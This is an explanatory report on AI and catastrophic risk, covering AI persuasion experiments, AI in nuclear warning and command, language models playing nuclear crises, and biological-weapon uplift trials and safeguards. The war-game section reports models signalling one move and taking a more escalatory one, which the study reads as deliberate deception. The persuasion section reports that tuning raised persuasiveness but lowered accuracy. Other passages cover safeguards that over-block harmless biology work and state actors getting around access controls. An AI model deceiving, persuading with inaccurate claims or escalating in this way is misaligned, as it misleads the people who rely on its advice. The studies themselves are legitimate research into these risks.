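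Experiments published in 2025 show that AI can change opinions by this much, at least for a while. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI that argued for one side, and rated it again. The researchers compared them with people no AI had tried to persuade.

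The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more so. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, roughly 40% of the effect remained.

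The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, much of it true. But the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is the most worrying result for public knowledge, because a campaign that cared only about winning would have a reason to accept the errors.

Opinions about well-known politicians moved less, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the AI moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

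In both studies, people had agreed to talk to an AI and gave it their attention for several minutes. A campaign would find it much harder to get millions of undecided people to do the same, and its opponents could use AI too. People who change their answer on a rating scale also may not change their vote or refuse a vaccine. The experiments are strong evidence that AI can persuade people who listen to it, but they don't show how much it has changed public opinion outside the laboratory.

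AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Some then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which countered those reasons with evidence, while the others discussed an unrelated subject. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated all but one true.

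AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In later experiments with about 2,700 Americans, Costello and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. It was about as good at strengthening belief as at weakening it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much less able to promote the theories. A further conversation could also undo the false beliefs it had created. AI's effect on public knowledge will therefore depend heavily on what companies allow their models to say, and on whether people who already distrust official sources choose to use accurate models.

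## Nuclear war: deterrence theory, false alarms and simulated crises

Leaders in a nuclear crisis may have only minutes to decide whether an attack is real, so a false belief could do more harm than in almost any other situation. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Part of the usual explanation is deterrence, or preventing an attack by threatening a response so destructive that attacking makes no sense.

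### Why the ability to retaliate has to survive

The threat of nuclear retaliation deters a nuclear attack only if the country attacked could still retaliate afterwards, an ability called second-strike capability. If one country could destroy all of another's nuclear weapons in a surprise strike, it would have little retaliation to fear. Countries therefore protect their missiles by hiding them in submarines, driving them around on large trucks or burying them in concrete silos.

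In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Bunn (2026) writes that deterrence makes a rational decision to start a nuclear war hard to imagine, but he lists six kinds of reason why a leader might still use nuclear weapons first. AI bears most directly on three. Leaders might strike because they believe an attack is coming, because they want to stop an enemy from gaining a dangerous new ability, or because they fear losing their missiles. All three depend on beliefs about the enemy, which may be wrong.

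People close to past crises thought deterrence could fail. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy guessed that the chance of nuclear war was one in three. Bunn notes that in 2022 American agencies estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea.

A first strike has to succeed almost completely to be worth attempting. Suppose a country keeps four submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the four outcomes are independent, the attacker has a 6% chance of sinking them all. At 90% each, that rises to 66%. There is still a one-in-three chance that at least one submarine survives, with enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. But the outcomes may not be independent, because a new detection method that worked on one submarine would probably work on the others. The chance of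 losing all four could then be close to 90%.

### Finding hidden submarines and mobile missiles

AI could help find submarines and mobile missiles by sorting through more satellite images and sonar recordings than people can, and by steering large numbers of drones. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Submission on Autonomous Weapons Systems to the UN Secretary-General* warns that swarms of autonomous weapons might reveal submarines or mobile missiles that now seem safe. A government that feared this could put its nuclear weapons on higher alert in a crisis, which would make accidental or unintended use more likely.

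Fast detection matters a great deal when the target can move. Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher that travels at 40 kilometres an hour. If analysts need an hour to spot it, the launcher could by then be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres. If AI spots it in ten minutes, a sixth of the time, the circle is about 140 square kilometres, or 36 times smaller.

The launchers' owner can respond with decoys. Suppose it has 50 real launchers and 200 convincing fakes. An attacker who can't tell them apart has to hit all 250. If AI classifies each object correctly 90% of the time, it identifies 45 of the real launchers and mistakes 20 fakes for real ones. The attacker then has only 65 objects to hit, but five real launchers survive. The owner can also use AI to design better fakes. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, points out that military AI can produce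 unpredictable results in situations outside its training data, and a good decoy is meant to create such a situation. Submarines have a further advantage because light and radio waves travel only a short way through seawater.

Five surviving missiles might be enough to deter an attack, unless the attacker expects to shoot them down, so missile defence adds to the worry about detection. The United States announced plans for a much larger missile defence system, the "Golden Dome", in January 2025.

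In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, an American research organisation, concluded that even modest progress in AI could weaken nuclear stability by 2040, partly because governments react to what they think a rival's AI can do. But they also thought that better intelligence could stop countries from misreading each other.

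Armed forces keep their progress in detection secret. An article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks calls the discussion of AI and unintended nuclear escalation "largely speculative". Given the physical obstacles, it seems unlikely that any country could soon rely on destroying all of a large nuclear power's weapons. Fear of such a strike is the more immediate danger, especially for countries with small arsenals.

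The same tools could help countries verify arms-control treaties by counting silos, bombers and launchers in satellite images. Countries currently have little to verify, because New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). An AI system that can count another country's mobile missiles for verification may also be able to target them.

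### Less time to decide

A missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than half that time. Before it arrives, officers have to detect the launch, judge whether it is real and brief the president. To launch land-based missiles before the attack destroys them, the president also has to decide and give the order within the same period.

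Garcia fears that AI will speed up fighting until leaders feel compelled to authorise a response before they fully understand what is happening. Each side's faster systems also push the other to build its own. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes how the US military used AI to identify possible targets in the 2026 war with Iran, which made targeting much faster. Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of acting on inadequately checked intelligence. The example doesn't establish that AI made the mistake, but it does show why saving time with AI is of little use if people stop checking the intelligence.

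AI could also give leaders more time. If officers need ten minutes to assess a warning and AI cuts this to three, the president gains seven minutes, provided nobody uses them to act sooner. Without AI, analysts may struggle to get through all the satellite and radar data in a crisis. Agahi reports that a Pentagon unit plans to develop technology that combines these sources and finds connections people might miss.

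A government is under the most pressure to act quickly when it expects to lose its nuclear weapons if it waits. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait for proof of an attack, even until the first warheads explode, and still retaliate. AI that made submarines easier to find would therefore increase the pressure to act quickly. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, recommends that countries move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time regardless of what AI can do.

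### Errors in warning and command systems

Nuclear command, control and communications are the systems that detect attacks, inform leaders and carry orders to nuclear forces. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026), a retired US Air Force general, distinguishes these systems from command itself, which is the authority to direct the forces. AI without any such authority could still change what a commander believes. Shanahan thinks this may be among the most serious risks, ahead of anyone giving AI direct control of the weapons.

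False alarms of nuclear attack are older than AI. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false and did not report an attack. The system's satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket flames.

Petrov had no better view of the American missile fields than the computer did, but he doubted its warning because of things it did not take into account. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, since so few would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radars had detected nothing. He later admitted that he had been far from certain. According to Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, people who ask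 for a human "in the loop" are presumably imagining someone like Petrov. But one officer's good judgement on one night is weak evidence about what other officers would do.

The probability that an alarm is real depends on the political situation. Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance of a surprise attack is one in a million, and that a warning system catches every attack but also raises a false alarm one day in a thousand. Then only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If the chance of attack rises to one in a thousand a day in a severe crisis, about half of all alarms are real, though the screen looks the same. September 1983 was a tense month because Soviet forces had just shot down a South Korean airliner. Sensor data don't contain this context, so somebody has to supply it.

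Other false alarms suggest which errors AI could catch. In November 1979 American computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In June 1980 a faulty chip made them show changing numbers of incoming missiles. Officers quickly exposed both errors by comparing the displays with the raw signals from satellites and radars, and software could have done the same. In January 1995 Russian radar detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch, but the news had not reached the radar crews. Better image recognition would have helped less there, because the rocket was real and the crews needed to know its purpose.

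Agahi makes a similar distinction between detecting a launch and judging whether it is a threat. The prospects for detection are good. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that identifies missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or flag a sensor that is behaving oddly and has probably broken.

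A more accurate warning system can be less safe, because people trust it more. Suppose an old system gives ten false alarms in a decade, and officers have a 1% chance of believing each one. The expected number of believed false alarms is 0.1. If a new system gives only one but officers have a 20% chance of believing it, the expected number doubles to 0.2. Psychologists call excessive trust in automated systems automation bias. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that nobody can observe how AI reaches its conclusions, so a false conclusion may look accurate. If an AI also explained a false alarm fluently, officers could find it harder to doubt than Petrov did.

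The US military seems in no hurry to put AI into its nuclear systems. According to Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work continues on areas such as protecting nuclear communications from hackers. This lowers the risk of errors within the nuclear systems, but does less to prevent errors from outside them, because intelligence analysis and conventional targeting also shape what leaders believe in a nuclear crisis.

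### Nuclear crises played by language models

Officials may also ask language models for advice, so researchers have started to test how the models handle a crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

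On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do (the signal) and chose what it would actually do (the action), which could differ. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one and notified only the side whose choice it had replaced.

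Payne measured bluffing by comparing what the models signalled with what they did. Signals matched actions about 70% of the time. Claude's signals matched its actions 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but it went further than it had signalled in 70% of cases at middle levels and 60% at the highest. Its opponents failed to adapt. Payne interprets this mismatch as deliberate deception and quotes written reasoning in which Claude acknowledges going further than expected. That reasoning supports his interpretation, but a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

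The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each of four levels of escalation. Tactical weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield, while strategic weapons could destroy an enemy's cities and main forces.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or warnings | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic strikes | Full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
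| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear warnings in 40 turns. Full strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and an accident introduced by the program turned it into all-out war.

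GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. With no stated time limit, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of games. A safety test without a deadline would have missed this. However, the games with deadlines also had different plots, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the plot.

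Nuclear threats and attacks usually failed to make opponents back down, with the other side de-escalating only 25% of the time. Eight of the 30 available options were concessions, including minor ones, but no model ever chose any of them. Models that were losing sometimes fought less fiercely, but the mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices.

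Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to yield, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The set-up probably contributed too. The games had winners and losers, in some scenarios the aggressor was warned that the opportunity might not come again, and the instructions described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. A human player with the same instructions might also be reluctant to compromise. Even so, the models had plenty of opportunities to yield, with eight options and more than 600 choices.

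### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A larger study in August 2026 used real countries and simpler questions. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country was deciding and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

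Models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

This looks very different from Payne's 95%, but the two studies count different things. Payne counted every game with at least one nuclear strike, and his games averaged about 31 decisions each. If a model chose nuclear use 2% of the time, independently at each decision, 47% of 31-decision games would include at least one strike. The length of the games could therefore account for up to about half of his figure. The rest presumably comes from the pressure to win and from facing an opponent that was also escalating.

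The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Even a fairly consistent model, one that gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt, would give the same answer in all five runs on only 44% of them. More worryingly, on 24% of the prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, did this on 42%. An adviser who asked once would not know that the next answer might be quite different. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness. A stricter setting might make the answers repeat more often, but it would partly hide how close the alternatives were in probability.

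The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on the added pressure. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the rate by about 8 percentage points at most. Jensen and colleagues don't call the difference between countries a bias, because some countries' real plans rely more on early nuclear threats.

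How readily a model escalates is also a poor guide to its other advice. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven. When the researchers added a "none of the above" option to a sample of 24 arms-control answers, models chose it 14 times, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. The fixed options had left out bargaining, which is a large part of diplomacy.

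### Why simulated choices don't predict what states will do

Neither study compared the models with people, so nobody can tell whether 23% is more or less than a group of officers would recommend. In the best-known human comparison, an older study from 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to national security experts and to language models. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered their answers. The exercise offered no nuclear options and tested models that are now several generations old. It gives some reason to expect that models and experts would differ, but it doesn't show how often people would choose to use nuclear weapons.

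Real leaders have faced several severe crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, while the models in Payne's tournament used them in almost every game. He suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and the Soviet leader Khrushchev. They may also have learned from Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. He also suggests that people's restraint may be more fragile than it has appeared, since we have seen few such crises.

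Unlike a model answering a prompt, a president hears from advisers who disagree, talks to allies, sends private messages to the enemy and can put off the decision. Simulations also lack real stakes, because nobody dies and the model has no country to lose. Developers replace their models within months, so the results may not hold for later ones. The language of the question matters too, since a study cited by Jensen and colleagues found that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

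The simulations are more informative about the advice people might receive. Kimball worries that commanders under pressure will get AI-generated lists of options that leave out creative solutions. Payne's models never chose a concession even when their list of options included several, so a model that wrote the list itself might well omit them. To find out whether this affects decisions, researchers would have to compare officers given an AI adviser in a war game with officers given only human staff, which would provide much better evidence than more games between models.

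### What the nuclear powers have promised

Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, all except Israel and North Korea have stated in one way or another that people will stay in control of any decision to use them. The statements vary in wording, and the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* calls them a "broad but loose consensus". In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed on the principle, which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step.

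These are statements of policy. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to reject the idea of an algorithm that launches missiles by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing it. Some might even have a reason to want one, since Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automation could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a president would order a retaliation that dooms both countries, but would have less reason to doubt a machine that retaliates automatically. A false alarm would then be much more dangerous, because nobody in Petrov's position could stop the response.

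Countries also disagree about what human control means, or haven't said. A person "in the loop" usually has to approve an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" watches and can intervene. Few states have explained which they mean, according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* explains that in American practice, people "in the loop" were supposed to check and analyse the warning systems' data as well as give the final order. If AI takes over the checking, a government could keep its promise of human control even though people only approve or reject the final order.

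At a conference in The Hague, the US State Department called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. "Informing" could include early warning and intelligence analysis. That standard would be hard to meet, because AI already supports intelligence work in conventional wars and the same analysts may serve both conventional and nuclear command.

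Arms-control groups returned to this gap in the autumn of 2026. Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because it lacks agreed definitions and any means of holding anyone to account. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what human control means if leaders depend on AI to tell them what is happening or just to keep up. If Petrov had received only an AI's conclusion, with no separate radar to consult and no time to think, his presence would have added little.

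Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, and to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends that every nuclear-armed country carry out regular independent reviews of how its systems could fail. Reviewers have assumed that equipment behaves largely as designed, which may no longer be true once it includes AI.

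Checking that other states comply with limits on AI in nuclear command would be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government could change the software in a command centre overnight, and no country will let a rival read its code. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recognises this problem and recommends that states limit themselves. Self-imposed limits make sense even without trust, because a country that launches on a false alarm is likely to suffer retaliation. They would do less to reassure a rival, though, because the rival can't verify them.

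Analysts disagree about how much time is left to reach an agreement on military AI. Garcia thinks the opportunity is closing, because armed forces find it hard to remove AI once they have built their routines around it. Perry World House is more hopeful, arguing that armed forces absorb technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply to uses of AI that will still be taking shape for years. The Pentagon gives nuclear AI low priority, which fits the hopeful view for the nuclear systems themselves. Garcia's warning is more convincing for the intelligence and targeting systems around them, where the US military already used AI in the war with Iran.

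## Pandemics and biological weapons: trials and expert estimates

Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and closely guarded. Equipment and materials for working with viruses and bacteria are much more common, because hospitals, universities and drug companies use them every day. Small groups have rarely managed to misuse them, partly because few people know enough biology and even fewer have the practical skill. AI might supply the knowledge and teach some of the skill. A pathogen can also spread by itself, so a handful of people could in principle cause harm on the scale of a war.

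For these reasons, people who worry about the misuse of AI often start with biology, as the Lancet Commission did when it said malicious AI had "extinction potential". In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology published a survey of more than 100 national security experts. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that 70% of them thought AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk that somebody develops a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. The experts worried most about AI helping people and states with little skill. Their opinions can't show whether AI gives them this help, but researchers have begun to test it.

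### How much protection inexperience gives

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the lack of it is a weaker barrier than many people assume. They rank laboratory skills by how long each takes to learn. A beginner can learn basic handling in days with a teacher, or in weeks alone. Learning to carry out a long procedure without missing a step takes weeks or months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

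They add that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022. Basic laboratory skill is therefore common. But those graduates were taught for years, so the figure is weak evidence that a beginner could learn the same skills from a chatbot.

AI might help beginners do what trained biologists can do, or help trained biologists do what only a few specialists in the world can. There are far fewer trained biologists than beginners, but the biologists need much less help.

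### Trials with and without AI

Uplift is how much AI improves people's performance. To measure it, researchers randomly assign volunteers to use AI or only the internet, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. If 20% of the AI group and 10% of the internet group finish a task, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of two.

AI greatly improves novices' performance on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. People using leading models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% range 2.6 to 6.9). They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for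 each question. Only ten of the volunteers did the multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between AI and the internet. The models often scored higher alone than the volunteers did with their help, so the volunteers weren't getting the most out of them.

The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found much less. Between June and August 2025, 153 beginners worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. They received training only in safety rules and how to use AI. Of the volunteers, 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

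Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55% of the internet group), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

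The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn many beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing all three tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The volunteers also had advantages that an attacker might not have. The laboratory was ready, with all the materials in stock, and they never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

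### Why the written and laboratory results differ

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Experts write such questions precisely and include the relevant facts, but a beginner in a laboratory may not know which facts matter, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong.

Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Volunteers in both groups of Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Over the eight weeks, volunteers with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

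However, bad advice may explain as much of the result as poor lab technique. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examines the volunteers' notebooks and conversations with AI. It concentrates on the DNA task, in which volunteers had to choose the right pieces and how to join them before starting the physical work. These choices require only reasoning, so AI should have been useful.

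Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the correct materials, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task. This low rate may not mean that practical skill was the main obstacle, because many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, of whom 41% succeeded.

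If all 60 people who reached this stage had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is probably an overestimate, because people who chose well may also have worked more carefully. Even so, better advice could plausibly have made a large difference. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly written questions better.

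The trial's results came out in February 2026, six months after it ended. Developers had released stronger models by then, so its conclusion about beginners may no longer hold. Reanalysing old conversations can't settle this, because better advice might only bring more people to the next difficult step. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with current models, preferably with a group of trained biologists as well.

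### What developers found in their own models

Developers describe their safety tests in "system cards", which they publish when they release a model. Anthropic's cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

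In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial with biologists who had PhDs but no background in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure that scientists had already published. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people using an older model. The Mythos Preview group's plans were significantly better than those of six people with only the internet, but even the best plan had two critical failures. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 a notable result.

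Two months later, Anthropic decided to treat Claude Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1, though the company could not be certain that it had. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It expected Mythos 5 to speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances of developing a new weapon. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version placed that version between the same two thresholds.

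The results for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November, are similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the graders' estimate that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for a slightly weaker model. Yet no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would cross it. A company that sets a vague threshold and grades its own model can keep finding that the model is just below it.

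OpenAI also rated GPT-5 "High" for biological and chemical risk in 2025 as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm. In 2026 it treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 as High. The International AI Safety Report 2026 says several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that new models would help beginners develop weapons. The report also says it is hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds them back. The ratings are therefore better evidence of the risks companies could no longer rule out than of how much their models help.

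### Safeguards and the people they stop

Blocking dangerous questions is difficult because legitimate researchers ask very similar ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that one version of GPT-5.6 answered 99% of safe biological requests but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. Anthropic's filters, by contrast, had been stopping too much harmless work, so the company cut the number of blocked biology requests to Claude Fable 5 by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

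One answer is to give some users more access than others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model sold in two forms. Anybody can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. This reduces the conflict between safety and usefulness, but it depends on Anthropic knowing who its customers are.

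Real cases suggest that this is hard. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases since December 2025 in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help making dangerous viruses more capable in order to study them. According to Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern were doing significant research and routinely getting around its access controls, but not as evidence of an imminent threat. The people in these cases were trained scientists, whereas most trials run outside the AI companies have tested beginners.

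### The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by people

Trials measure how AI affects a person's skill, but a catastrophe also requires an accident or someone who wants to cause one, so researchers have to rely on judgement to estimate the overall risk.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell back to about 0.4% if AI models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

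If these chances stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 3% at the baseline, 14% with stronger AI and 4% with stronger AI and safeguards. Such an epidemic is much smaller than the catastrophes in the 2022 tournament, which were defined as killing at least a tenth of humanity.

Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but it had already done so in 2025. Anyone who took the forecast literally would then have raised the baseline from 0.3% towards 1.5%. A later survey suggests that forecasters did not. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about a similar event in 2028, and the median was again 0.3%. The two surveys aren't exactly comparable, because the later one had a different mix of people and its definition included epidemics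 that caused $1 trillion in damage. But people may well find an ability less alarming once it exists and nothing terrible has happened.

The same 77 people predicted the results of the laboratory trial before they saw them.

| Forecasters | Would finish with internet only | Would finish with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

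Virologists made the least accurate predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, and the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters how the results of a future trial would change these estimates. If 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%. If half of the AI group succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. The forecasters therefore thought a fivefold increase in the success rate would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker would still need a motive, materials and time. They expected a repeat of the trial in 2026 to find a success rate of only 7% with AI. That forecast may be too low, because they made it before Rodriguez and colleagues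 showed how many failures had followed from bad advice.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases and expert opinion to estimate the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make dangerous viruses and also helped them plan attacks, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would add an expected 12,000 deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The laboratory trial found no gain of that size, but most of its volunteers were undergraduates, and the models they used were from 2025.

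These estimates of the yearly risk range from a few tenths of a per cent to a little over 1%. Like other forecasts of rare disasters, they are hard to check. The studies are more useful for comparing policies. For example, the 2025 forecast suggests that AI safeguards and DNA screening together could remove most of the added risk.

### Whether defence can arrive as fast as attack

AI can help defenders in many of the same ways. In June, Anthropic gave six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, 16 hours (about two working days) to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Independent experts estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

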